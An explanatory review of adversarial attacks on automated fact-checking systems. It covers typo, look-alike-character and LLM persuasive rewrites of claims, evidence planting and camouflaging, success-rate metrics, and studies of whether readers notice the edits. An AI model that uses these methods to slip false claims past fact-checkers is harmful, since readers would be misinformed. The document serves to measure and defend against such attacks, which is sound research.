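# Do adversarial edits that fool fact-checking models also mislead people, and how can this be measured?

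## What does it mean to fool a fact-checking model, and to fool a reader?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact do this work by hand, and Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, report that a single claim can take them several hours or days. Software is quicker, but people can trick it. Someone who wants a false claim to pass can reword the claim, or tamper with the sources that the software consults, until the verdict changes. Computer scientists call this an adversarial attack, and the change itself is an adversarial edit. They have devised dozens of such edits and counted how often each one makes a model err. Much less research has examined how these edits affect people, even though a false claim that gets past the software misinforms only those who read it, understand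 it and believe it.

### From claim to verdict

Guo and colleagues describe fact-checking software as a pipeline. The first stage, claim detection, picks out statements that the public would want checked and that evidence could settle, such as a figure for COVID-19 cases in January. It leaves out "Water is wet", which the public wouldn't want checked, and a remark about what time the speaker woke up, for which nobody could find evidence. Evidence retrieval then searches an encyclopedia, a document collection or the web for relevant passages. A model called the verifier compares the claim with these passages and gives a verdict, and a last step produces a justification, a short explanation of how the evidence leads to the verdict. Some pipelines now go further. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a competition task, new that year, in which the software writes the full article that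 a professional fact-checker would publish.

Most research on attacks uses FEVER, a collection of 185,445 short claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues built from Wikipedia (*FEVER*, 2018). Annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences and altered many of them. In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Supported means that the selected sentences give strong reason to believe the claim, and Refuted means that they give stronger reason to think it false. NotEnoughInfo means that nothing in Wikipedia settles the matter. These labels correspond to the verdicts true, false and undecided.

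One of their examples is the false claim "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." It is specific and checkable, so it passes the first stage. Retrieval then has to find a sentence such as "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", which is hard because the claim never mentions Hawaii and a search for Fiji would not lead there. Given that sentence, the verifier should label the claim Refuted, and the justification would be that an island in Hawaii cannot be the largest in Fiji.

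Other claims are less clear-cut. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to prefer NotEnoughInfo for "Shakira is Canadian" even when a sentence calling her a Colombian singer seems to refute it, since a person can hold two citizenships. When five annotators labelled the same 7,506 claims, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the "errors" that an edit causes will therefore be on claims where careful people also disagree.

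The labels are also weaker claims than "true" and "false". Guo and colleagues recommend "supported" and "refuted" because many systems never assess the evidence itself. If someone adds a false sentence to the encyclopedia, a verifier can correctly label a claim Supported by that sentence even though the claim is false.

### Verifiers in 2026

The systems in most attack studies retrieve evidence once and then classify the claim. Newer systems are agents, built on large language models, that search, read the results and search again before giving a verdict. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) gave such agents a condensed version of Agence France-Presse's fact-checking guidelines and tested them on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims from 50 fact-checking organisations that adds a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Accuracy was between 69 and 77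 per cent, depending on the underlying model. None of the four models used was among the strongest of late 2026, so the best available system could probably do better.

Finding the right evidence remains the main difficulty for fact-checking models, so an attacker who can disrupt retrieval attacks the weakest part of the system. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on four datasets. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced the retrieved passages with ones that human annotators had chosen. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and Yan (2025) saw the same pattern when they tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims from PolitiFact. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped and web search helped moderately, while PolitiFact's own summaries helped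 a great deal.

Ordinary users already rely on verifiers of this sort. On the social network X, people can ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true, and volunteers can attach corrections called Community Notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) counts 30,390 such questions to Grok about 29,294 posts, and only 968 of those posts displayed a note. AI also writes notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of the notes that raters found helpful in June 2026, although human ratings still decide which notes the public sees.

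### What attackers change

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest catalogue of attacks. It sorts 53 attacks by target: 38 alter or invent claims, 13 alter or invent evidence, and 2 create both together. It also sorts them by the size of the edit, from single characters to whole articles. The Fiji claim can illustrate most of these categories.

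| Size of edit | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fiji's largest island is Kauai. | Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian island. |
| Character | Fiji's largset island is Kauai. | Kaua1 is the oldest Hawaiian island. |
| Word | Fiji's biggest island is Kauai. | Kauai is the oldest Fijian island. |
| Sentence | Turns out the biggest island they've got in Fiji is Kauai. | Kauai is older than its neighbours. |

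The three edited claims all make the original false statement, which real attacks do not always manage.

The edits to the evidence differ in purpose as well as size. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) distinguish camouflaging, which hides the relevant fact, from planting, which introduces a false one. "Kauai is older than its neighbours" is an example of camouflaging. The sentence is harmless and no longer bears on Fiji, so the verdict changes to NotEnoughInfo. "Kauai is the oldest Fijian island" plants a falsehood that could help get a false claim labelled Supported. Abdelnabi and Fritz found that planting works even when the genuine evidence remains beside the fake, whereas camouflaging requires the attacker to replace the original text.

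Other attacks change the claim and evidence together. For example, the Fiji claim and its refuting sentence can be joined by a second pair in which the facts are reversed, with the claim "Kauai is a Hawaiian island" and the evidence "Kauai is the largest island in Fiji". The evidence refutes the claim in both pairs, but if the evidence is swapped between them, it supports the claim in both. A verifier that has learnt to guess from the wording of a claim alone fails on this set, because each claim occurs once with each label. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on pairs of this kind fell by more than 20 points, to below 60 per cent. Such pairs help show whether a model relies on the claim's wording alone, but they have little bearing on readers, who would rarely meet an invented encyclopedia entry next to the claim it contradicts.

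The size of an edit is a poor predictor of how much it harms a verifier's accuracy. Typos are among the most disruptive edits in the tests that Liu and colleagues review, for both older classifiers and language models. Full rewrites can also be very disruptive. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) tests persuasive rewrites in two attack settings. In the milder setting, they lowered accuracy on FEVER by up to 17.9 points even though the verifiers had the correct evidence, while standard edits lowered it by at most 10 points. In the harsher setting, accuracy fell by an average of about 67 to 72 points, depending on the verifier. These verifiers were small models by 2026 standards. For a reader, a typo leaves the sentence nearly intact, while a rewrite can change its tone, emphasis and sometimes its meaning.

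### Counting the model's failures

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate:

attack success rate = (claims judged correctly before the edit and wrongly after it) ÷ (claims judged correctly before the edit)

The denominator of the success rate leaves out claims that the verifier already had wrong, since an attacker gets no credit for those. In *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), edited claims lowered the accuracy of a language model with web search from 90.5 to 57.4 per cent. Dividing the 33.1-point drop by 90.5 gives 36.6 per cent, the success rate the paper reports. This calculation is exact only if no edit turns a wrong verdict into a right one; otherwise, the drop understates the number of successes.

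An attack success rate can combine different kinds of failure. In an invented example, a verifier correctly labels 80 false claims and 90 true ones before they are edited. After the edits, it labels 8 of the false claims Supported, 16 of the false claims NotEnoughInfo, and 27 of the true claims Refuted. The attack success rate is 51 out of 170, or 30 per cent, but only 8 of the 80 false claims, or 10 per cent, now pass as true. More than half of the successful attacks make the verifier reject a true claim.

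These errors harm people in different ways. A false claim that the model marks as true can spread with a verdict that supports it. A true claim marked false can lead readers to reject something they should believe, and a study of that harm would have to show people true statements and measure disbelief. The harm from an undecided verdict depends on how a platform uses it. If the platform attaches warnings only to refuted claims, a false claim that moves to NotEnoughInfo reaches the reader without a warning, just as one marked Supported would.

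Published figures often mix these cases. In the tables that Liu and colleagues compiled, 21 of the 38 attacks on claims do not target a particular wrong verdict. Definitions of attack success rate also vary. Liu and colleagues list a narrower one, which counts only the reversal that the attacker intended, and a separate "system fail rate" for any wrong verdict. In the invented example, the narrower definition would exclude the 16 undecided verdicts and, with the same denominator, lower the rate from 30 to 21 per cent. Rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same claims.

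### What can happen to a reader

A reader is an ordinary member of the audience who sees only the edited text. Researchers pay raters, by contrast, to compare or label texts, often with both versions side by side. A rater who can see the original may spot a swapped word at once.

A reader who sees an edited false claim may understand it to mean the same thing as the original, may notice that someone has altered the text, may believe the claim, and may act on it or share it. Any of these can happen without the others.

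Someone from Honolulu who reads "Fiji's biggest island is Kauai" understands the false statement, sees nothing odd in the wording, disbelieves it and scrolls on. If an edit scrambles so many letters that the sentence becomes unreadable, the reader notices the tampering but has no statement to believe or share. If an edit weakens the claim to "Kauai is an island in the Pacific", the reader rightly believes it, but the claim is no longer false. Some people repost whatever a favourite account publishes without reading it, so they can spread the claim without understanding or believing it.

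Noticing an edit is especially easy to confuse with disbelieving the claim. A reader who sees "largset" may assume the writer was in a hurry and still believe the claim. Another reader may reject a sentence with no typos because of something they learnt at school. Asking people whether a claim is true therefore does not show whether they suspected it had been altered.

Sharing a claim is also different from believing it. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning labels reduced both belief and sharing, as separate findings, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. Much of the evidence from real platforms covers only behaviour. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a Community Note appeared, and another in which notes roughly doubled the odds that users would delete their own misleading posts. These figures do not measure belief, since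 a person may delete a post out of embarrassment and still believe it.

Edits to evidence reach different readers, those who open the source to see why the model reached its verdict. Abdelnabi and Fritz argue that camouflaged evidence may also seem inconclusive to these readers, and that planted evidence may deceive them outright. Some edits affect only the model. For example, an invisible character inside a word can disrupt the model's processing while the sentence looks unchanged on the screen. The reader still sees the correct evidence and may overrule the verdict.

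### Raising belief and preserving it

An experiment on an edited claim can test whether the edit makes people believe the claim more, and whether people still believe the claim once it has fooled the verifier. An attacker needs only the second, so an edit can succeed without making the claim more believable.

Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 readers believe a false claim in its original wording and 38 of another 100 believe the edited version. The edit has made the claim no more convincing, and perhaps slightly less. Now suppose that the platform puts a warning on every claim its verifier labels false, and that only 25 of 100 readers believe the original when it carries the warning. The edited claim fools the verifier, so 38 of 100 readers believe it instead of 25, entirely because the warning is missing.

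An experiment that presented people with only the two wordings, without warnings, would show no increase in belief. That result would not mean readers are safe, though a large fall in belief would protect them. If the edit made the claim so clumsy that only 20 of 100 people believed it, the attacker would have misled more people by posting the original, even with the warning.

How much the missing warning matters depends on whether someone else can supply it. When someone asks Grok about a post, the answer goes straight to that person. On Community Notes, a fooled AI writer may decline to propose a note, but human contributors can still write one. Miller and colleagues found that 30 per cent of the posts with helpful notes had notes written only by humans. An attack success rate measured in the laboratory does not account for these contributors.

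We also learn little about readers from the usual measures. Most of those that Liu and colleagues list in their survey assess the verifier's accuracy or its retrieval of evidence. The closest to a human test assess the quality of the edited text, such as whether a claim is grammatical and correctly labelled, or how two annotators score it from 1 to 5. None records whether an ordinary reader believed the claim. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that the attacks' "ability to evade human detection remains underexplored", and ask researchers to evaluate success from the perspectives of both the system and people. Their conclusion covers only fact-checking in the strict sense, since they left out related tasks such as fake news detection. "Human detection" could mean that a reader notices the edit or that a reader recognises the claim as false, and an edit may escape one but not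 the other.

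## Do the edited claims still make the same false statement?

An edit can change a verifier's verdict by changing what the claim says, in which case the new verdict may be correct. Suppose a bridge opened in 1991. The claim "The bridge opened in 1990" is false, and a working verifier labels it Refuted. If an attacker changes 1990 to 1991, the verifier labels the claim Supported. Anyone who only counts changed verdicts would record a successful attack, even though the new verdict is correct and a reader who believes the edited claim believes something true.

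Suppose instead that the bridge opened in 1975. Changing 1990 to 1991 then replaces one false date with another. A verifier that accepts the new date has made a mistake, but the attacker still hasn't made it accept the original claim. An attack is a valid success only if the verdict is wrong and the edited claim still makes the original false statement.

Other kinds of text leave more room for careless edits than fact-checking claims do. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) describes an attack on a model that flags propaganda in news articles. The original sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and praises the Trump administration's firmness towards Russia. Changing "Despite" to "Given" made the model label it free of propaganda. The new word reverses the logic of the sentence, but the loaded phrase about hysteria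 is still there, so the sentence is still propaganda and the model is wrong. A fact-checking claim, however, may be only ten words long, and the date, name or place that an edit alters is often what makes the claim false.

### The BODEGA score

Researchers usually guard against altered meaning by requiring a minimum similarity between the original text and the edited one. Przybyła and colleagues point out that there is no easy way to choose a minimum that guarantees the correct label stays the same. Their benchmark, BODEGA, grades the similarity instead:

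BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the model's verdict changes and 0 if it does not. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a separate model that rates how closely two passages agree in meaning, from 0 to 1. Character similarity uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

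character similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The claim "The bridge opened in 1990." has 26 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. Changing the year to 1991 replaces one of them, so the character similarity is 1 − 1/26, or 0.962. If the verdict changes and the BLEURT semantic similarity is 0.95 (an invented figure), the BODEGA score is 1 × 0.95 × 0.962 = 0.91.

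A harmless rewording, "The bridge opened back in 1990.", adds five characters, for a length of 31 and a character similarity of 0.839. With the same 0.95 for meaning, it scores 0.80, which is lower than the edit that made the claim true. BLEURT would have to rate the change of year below about 0.83 to reverse the order. Przybyła and colleagues chose BLEURT partly because its training included contradictions, so it might rate the change that low, but the score has no other protection against a changed fact.

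The problem is worse in BODEGA's fact-checking task, where the model receives a claim together with its evidence and the attacker may edit either. The software scores how well the claim and the evidence each keep their original meaning, then averages the two scores. If the attacker edits only the claim, the evidence scores close to 1, so even a claim that scores only 0.6 gets an average of about 0.8.

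### Human raters reverse the ranking

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which six teams edited texts to fool three models on five tasks. The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA scores, then had people judge the edits for one combination of task and model. They chose fact-checking with FEVER claims, where they expected small changes to matter most, and a "surprise" classifier that the teams first saw a week before the deadline. The classifier is small by 2026 standards, but its developers had trained it to resist attacks.

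The organisers drew 100 successful edits at random from each team, giving 600 pairs of original and edited text. Twelve annotators, six from the organisers and six from the competing teams, assessed them. Each pair went to one organiser and one participant, who saw both versions with the differences highlighted. Both judged whether the edit preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When they disagreed, another organiser made the final decision. Agreement between the first two annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52.

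The table sets their judgements beside the automatic scores for the same task and model.

| Team | Main kind of edit | Verdicts changed | Semantic similarity | BODEGA score | Meaning preserved, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Words replaced or removed | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% |
| OpenFact | Words replaced or inserted | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% |
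| Palöri | Words replaced | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, some words replaced | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% |

The BODEGA scores and the raters' percentages give almost opposite rankings. Their Spearman's rank correlation is −0.94, on a scale from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

Some of this disagreement arises because the BODEGA score depends on how many verdicts the edits change, whereas the raters saw only edits that had already changed one. SINAI lost half its possible score because half its edits failed, regardless of whether they preserved the meaning. The semantic similarity score is also averaged over successful edits only, yet its rank correlation with the raters' percentages is 0.09, or practically none. TextTrojaners scored higher on semantic similarity than MMU_NLP,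 but the raters found that MMU_NLP preserved the meaning in 96 edits out of 100 and TextTrojaners in 7.

Przybyła and colleagues attribute the low percentages to how the teams chose words. OpenFact's edits often changed times and places. TextTrojaners picked words that fit the surrounding sentence, regardless of what the original word meant. The organisers give changing 1990 to 1991 as an example of a small edit that alters a claim's meaning. TurQUaz instead inserted spaces into words, which sometimes made the sentence nonsensical.

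Multiplying the share of verdicts changed by the share of meanings preserved gives a rough estimate of the share of edits that did both. The estimate is 65 per cent for MMU_NLP, 62 for TurQUaz, 50 for SINAI, 14 for Palöri, 11 for OpenFact and 7 for TextTrojaners. TextTrojaners ranks last despite having the best automatic score for this task, while MMU_NLP ranks first even though it failed on a third of the texts.

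A sample of 100 edits per team is too small to separate 11 per cent from 14, and people from the competing teams supplied half of the initial judgements. Neither problem could plausibly explain the gap between 96 and 14 per cent. However, the raters judged only whether the meaning had changed, not whether the edited claim was true or false, and about half of the texts in the test paired a true claim with its evidence. Some of the 93 TextTrojaners edits that failed may have replaced one falsehood with another, like the bridge that really opened in 1975. The 99 per cent for look-alike characters also measures only whether the meaning survived. Because the changes were highlighted, the test could not show whether a reader would notice them.

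### Taking claims apart

Human raters are too slow to check every edit in a large study. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, automate the judgement by splitting each claim into parts: a subject, a relation, an object, and any modifiers on which its truth depends, such as dates, places, quantities, negations and words like "only". A language model then tests whether the rewritten claim still implies each part, and fixed rules compare details such as dates and numbers. If any part has disappeared, the rewrite fails. The result is a stricter success rate:

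validity-aware success rate = (rewrites that fool the verifier and keep every part of the original claim) ÷ (claims judged correctly before the rewrite)

The denominator is the same as for the ordinary attack success rate, so the two figures are directly comparable.

The test claim "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010" is false because the film dates from 2007. A rewrite by the language model Mistral-7B gives the year as 2007 and adds that some insiders claim the filming took place in 2005. A rewrite by GPT-4.1 cites insider reports that the film was an American production made in 2010. Both rewrites changed the verifier's verdict, so both count toward the ordinary success rate. Only GPT-4.1's version counts as valid, because it still makes the false statement about 2010.

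Cen and colleagues had both language models rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five styles, then tested the rewrites on two verifiers, one built on Gemma-7B and one on BERT. All of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026. The most extreme result came from Mistral-7B when it left out or weakened details. The Gemma verifier had judged 375 of the original claims correctly, and these rewrites changed its verdict on 294 of them, a success rate of 78.40 per cent. Only one of the 294 still made the original false statement, so the validity-aware rate is 1 out of 375, or 0.27 per cent.

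Another claim in the set, "Danger UXB is a desk," shows how this happens. GPT-4.1, working in the same style, changed it to the true claim "Danger UXB is a television series." The verifier correctly stopped refuting the claim, but the ordinary success rate counted this as a successful attack.

Not every attack collapses in this way. GPT-4.1 also produced more elaborate rewrites, such as one that calls Danger UXB a type of desk and mentions in passing a television series of the same name. These rewrites changed the BERT verifier's verdict on 57.10 per cent of claims, and 51.66 per cent were valid successes. Mistral-7B, asked for the same style, had an ordinary rate of 90.03 per cent but a valid rate of 15.11 per cent. GPT-4.1 was therefore more than three times as effective by the valid rate, although Mistral-7B looks much more dangerous by the ordinary one. The gap between the two rates depends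 on the language model that does the rewriting, the style and the verifier, so readers of older attack studies cannot apply a standard correction to the reported success rates.

The usual similarity filters also leave the success rate far above the valid rate. When GPT-4.1 left out or weakened details, its success rate against the Gemma verifier was 41.07 per cent. Removing every rewrite below a similarity threshold lowered this only to 40.27 per cent, while the valid rate was 2.13 per cent.

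AtomEval also makes errors. Two expert annotators checked 400 rewrites and agreed closely on which were valid (a kappa of 0.84). AtomEval matched their final labels on 87.5 per cent of the rewrites. The annotators rejected 40 of the 210 rewrites that AtomEval accepted, and accepted 10 that it rejected. Because AtomEval is too lenient more often than it is too strict, the true gap between ordinary and valid success may be wider than the published figures suggest.

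Cen and colleagues took 40 rewrites that had fooled a verifier but failed the validity test, and had GPT-4.1 restore the missing or altered facts with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the test, but only 9 still fooled the verifier. The other 31 had fooled it because their meaning had changed.

### How attackers check their own rewrites

Many attack studies report that people have confirmed the rewrites keep the original meaning. The strength of this evidence depends on which rewrites those people saw.

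In *CAMOUFLAGE*, Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) asked three graduate students to compare 200 original political claims with rewritten versions. The students agreed perfectly on whether the rewrites were coherent (a Fleiss' kappa of 1.0) but less well on whether they made the same core claim as the originals (0.61). This suggests that people find it much easier to judge whether a rewrite makes sense than whether it keeps the original meaning.

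Bethany and colleagues used the students' answers to set thresholds for automatic checks, which then determined whether each rewrite in the main experiment was acceptable. The students did not judge the successful rewrites from that experiment. On the 200 pairs, the checks never accepted a rewrite that the students had rejected, and they rejected many that the students had approved. However, the researchers chose the thresholds on those same 200 pairs to get this result, so it is little evidence of how the checks perform on new claims.

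Their own list of successful rewrites gives reason to doubt that the edited claims still make the same false statement. One original claim says that Senator Raphael Warnock "voted with Biden to slash Medicare spending." In the rewrite, Warnock backs measures that "could impact Medicare allocations", which could also describe an increase in spending. The rewrite of another claim, that Fox News sought the legal "right to tell lies", adds "reportedly" and "if considered in some contexts". Both rewrites passed every automatic check.

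In the attack on a language model with web search, described earlier, the original and the rewrite had to be highly similar and each had to imply the other while the software was refining the rewrite. For the final count, the researchers relaxed both rules and accepted a lower similarity as long as the two versions did not contradict each other. Human evaluators reviewed the rewrites that met only the relaxed rules, and confirmed that the factual intent was unchanged and the text was readable. This puts human effort where the software is least reliable. However, rewrites that met the strict rules did not require human review, and the results of Cen and colleagues show that a rewrite can be highly similar to the original and still change a fact.

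The same researchers also tested the attack without a check on meaning during refinement. The share of verdicts that changed was similar, at 43.3 per cent compared with 42.1 per cent with the check, but the share that passed the final review fell from 36.6 to 23.1 per cent. Without the check, nearly half of the attack's apparent successes were invalid because the edits had changed the claims' meaning too much.

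Automatic rewriting may often alter facts, whether or not the text evades anything. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) audited 11 commercial "humanizers", which rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors take it for human writing. The outputs date from October 2026, so the tools are recent, but they are meant to fool detectors of AI text, not fact-checkers. A program compared each rewrite with its source to find numbers, dates, names and quoted passages that had changed or vanished. Depending on the tool, it found such changes in 35 to 65 per cent of the documents that contained these details. Many of the changes were to the wording of quoted passages, which need not make a text false. For numbers (including dates) and names alone, the range was 11 to 58 per cent.

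Tools that evaded detectors better did not reliably alter more facts. Across 11 tools, the rank correlation between evasion and the share of details kept was −0.46, which suggests a trade-off. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.65 to 0.08, so the data fit anything from a fairly strong trade-off to none. The two tools worst at evasion still altered details in 55 and 45 per cent of documents, so text that fails to evade detectors may still have altered facts.

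Wang and colleagues validated their program only with AI annotators, and it misses some changes that a person would catch. In one text, the advice to rest two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before. The program accepted the rewrite because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in it. It could miss changes to fact-checking claims in the same way, because an edit can keep all the numbers and names but change the relation between them.

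### Can the test be too strict?

A rewrite can leave readers believing a false claim without stating it, and what readers believe is what matters to someone spreading the claim. One example from Bethany and colleagues is the claim "They passed the flu off as COVID-19", followed by a prediction that the same will happen with monkeypox and shingles. The successful rewrite begins "There is a narrative suggesting that" and then describes the accusation. The new sentence is literally true because some people do say this, so a verifier that accepts it has arguably judged it correctly. A reader may still conclude that officials relabelled the flu.

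Excluding such rewrites leaves out a familiar way of spreading rumours and makes the attack look weaker than it is, but including them counts defensible verdicts as the verifier's errors. The researchers who attacked the search-enabled model relaxed their final rules for a similar reason, arguing that misleading a fact-checking system often requires a subtle shift in meaning.

Existing tests differ on which edits preserve the original false statement. AtomEval accepts additions. For example, "Danger UXB is a desk that was once used in a British government office" passes because it still says that Danger UXB is a desk. Bethany and colleagues instructed their students that any additional claim meant the two texts did not match, so the same sentence would fail their test. However, AtomEval rejects weakened claims such as "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture", even though this is still false and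 the same evidence refutes it.

Much of the disagreement disappears if researchers record more than a single pass or fail. Raters who see the original claim can judge whether the edited claim still makes the same false statement and, if it doesn't, whether the new statement is true or false. They can't judge whether a technically true rewrite leaves readers believing the original claim, because they already know which claim it came from. Testing that requires readers who see only the rewrite and then answer a question about the original claim. "The bridge opened in 1991" would be harmless by all of these standards, but the rewrite about the flu might not be.

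Until someone runs that test, the two success rates give a rough range. The validity-aware rate counts a changed verdict only if the rewrite still makes the original false statement, so it is a cautious minimum. The ordinary rate counts every changed verdict, whether or not the rewrite still makes that statement, so it is a maximum. For GPT-4.1's elaborate rewrites against the BERT verifier, the range is 51.66 to 57.10 per cent, so the choice of test hardly matters. For Mistral-7B's omissions against the Gemma verifier, it is 0.27 to 78.40 per cent, so the result depends almost entirely on what readers infer from a claim with its details missing.

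## Do readers notice that a text has been altered?

Readers see only the edited version, so they have to spot an edit from clues in the text, such as an odd word, a misspelling or a sentence that doesn't make sense. The main experiments on this attacked models that classify reviews of films, restaurants and other services as positive or negative. Reviews express opinions, so these experiments can show whether readers notice an edit, but not whether they believe a false statement.

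### Swapped words in reviews

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults, 136 of them native or bilingual English speakers. The researchers altered reviews of at most 50 words using nine published programs that replace words in a text until a model changes its verdict. They kept only edits that had fooled DistilBERT, a small model.

The questionnaire had three parts. In the first, each person read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, and never saw two versions of the same review. Participants marked each review positive or negative, rated how clear its meaning was, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who chose the computer then picked out the words that looked changed. In the second part, participants saw four more altered reviews, learned how many words had changed in each,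 and had to pick out exactly that many words. In the third, they compared those four reviews with the originals.

Participants gave the correct label to 88.78 per cent of the unaltered reviews and 71.86 per cent of the altered ones, so the edits account for a drop of about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that the edits changed how people understood the 28.14 per cent of altered reviews that participants mislabelled, because participants also mislabelled 11.22 per cent of the unaltered reviews. Accuracy varied widely with the program that made the edits, from 87.5 per cent for one program to 55.4 per cent for each of the two programs with the lowest scores, which is only slightly better than guessing.

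When participants knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38 per cent of them. Without that hint, they found 45.28 per cent of the changed words in the reviews they had flagged as altered. The counts that Dyrmishi and colleagues publish suggest that the programs had replaced between a fifth and a quarter of the words in the second part's reviews on average. Someone picking words at random would be right about that often, so participants did roughly twice as well as chance.

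### Why 60 per cent needs a comparison

Participants flagged 60.33 per cent of the altered reviews as computer-altered, and wrongly flagged 21.43 per cent of the unaltered ones. The comparison matters because participants who were suspicious of everything would also have flagged many altered reviews. The difference between the two rates indicates that the edits raised suspicion by about 39 percentage points, although participants still missed about four in ten altered reviews.

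The same problem affects a comparison between groups of readers. People with professional-level English flagged 64.6 per cent of the altered reviews, and native speakers flagged 57.0 per cent. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat the higher figure as greater accuracy, but without each group's figure for unaltered reviews, it could equally mean that the first group was more likely to flag any review, altered or not.

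Wrong suspicions matter even more outside the experiment, where probably far fewer than half of texts are altered. Suppose someone has altered 100 of the 10,000 posts in a feed. Readers who flagged posts at the same rates as in the experiment would catch about 60 of the altered posts but also flag about 2,120 genuine ones, so fewer than 3 in 100 of their flags would be correct.

Ordinary readers probably notice less than these participants did. They were told in advance that a program might have replaced some words, and were asked about it after every review, whereas people scrolling through a feed get no such warning. The edits were also heavy. In the first part of the questionnaire, suspicion rose with the share of words replaced, and that share was over a fifth in more than three-fifths of the altered reviews. Swapping one word in a ten-word claim replaces only a tenth of it.

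Participants were also more suspicious of altered reviews that they found unclear. They flagged 86.8 per cent of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5 per cent of those they rated "very clear". The second figure is close to the 21.43 per cent for unaltered reviews, which suggests that an edit may attract little suspicion if the meaning stays clear. However, the same person gave both answers, and someone who already suspected a review may have rated it less clear as a result.

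### Two earlier experiments

Three years earlier, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, obtained almost the same result from shorter texts. They showed crowdworkers a shuffled mix of original and altered film-review sentences about 20 words long, and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers flagged 57.0 per cent of the altered sentences and 18.6 per cent of the originals. Some of the edits were obvious, such as when a program called TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick".

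Morris and colleagues (2020) then tightened the program's rules. Replacement words had to be closer in meaning to the originals, the whole sentence had to stay more similar, and the changes could not introduce errors that a grammar checker detected. With these rules, the workers' overall accuracy at identifying altered texts fell from 69.2 to 58.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But the edits also fooled the model much less often, with the success rate falling from 86.6 to 10.6 per cent.

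Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, tested whether people could choose better word substitutions than programs. They had 43 crowdworkers edit film reviews one word at a time while seeing how a model classified them, and ran four programs on the same reviews. A separate group then rated how natural each text was, from 1 to 5. Successful human edits lowered the average rating by 0.50 points. The effect of the four programs' edits ranged from a drop of 0.67 points to a rise of 0.16.

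None of the differences in naturalness between human edits and the programs' successful edits was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that they are equally natural, because the comparison included only about 50 human edits, too few for a precise estimate. It was limited to edits that kept the review's positive or negative message, and only 58 per cent of the successful human edits did. For one of the programs, the data were consistent with edits anywhere from slightly less natural to much more natural than people's.

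| | Morris and colleagues | Mozes and colleagues | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews | Film and service reviews of up to 50 words |
| Words replaced | About 19% | About 4–8% | Usually more than 20% |
| Question to readers | Real or computer-altered? | How natural, from 1 to 5? | Human-written or computer-altered? |
| Altered texts flagged | 57.0% | Not asked | 60.3% |
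| Unaltered texts flagged | 18.6% | Not asked | 21.4% |

The milder result in 2021 is compatible with the other two. Mozes and colleagues used longer reviews, replaced a smaller share of the words, and left out edits that reversed the message. They also never asked readers whether anyone had altered the text. A reader can find a review slightly awkward and give it a 3 without suspecting that a computer was involved, particularly since many of the original reviews were informal and got low ratings too.

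All three experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The programs swapped single words to fool models far smaller than those of late 2026, and the clumsiest swaps produced sentences that hardly anyone would write. The results are weak evidence of whether readers would notice a change when an attacker asks a language model to rephrase the whole claim.

### Fluent rewrites

A rewrite by a language model usually contains no word that looks out of place, so the remaining clues are in the style, which people differ greatly in their ability to recognise. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of news and magazine-style articles. Four participants who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 56.7 per cent of the AI articles, almost the same share as the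 crowdworkers who had judged altered film reviews in 2020. But they also flagged about 52 per cent of the human articles, so they were close to guessing. Even so, their confidence averaged 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

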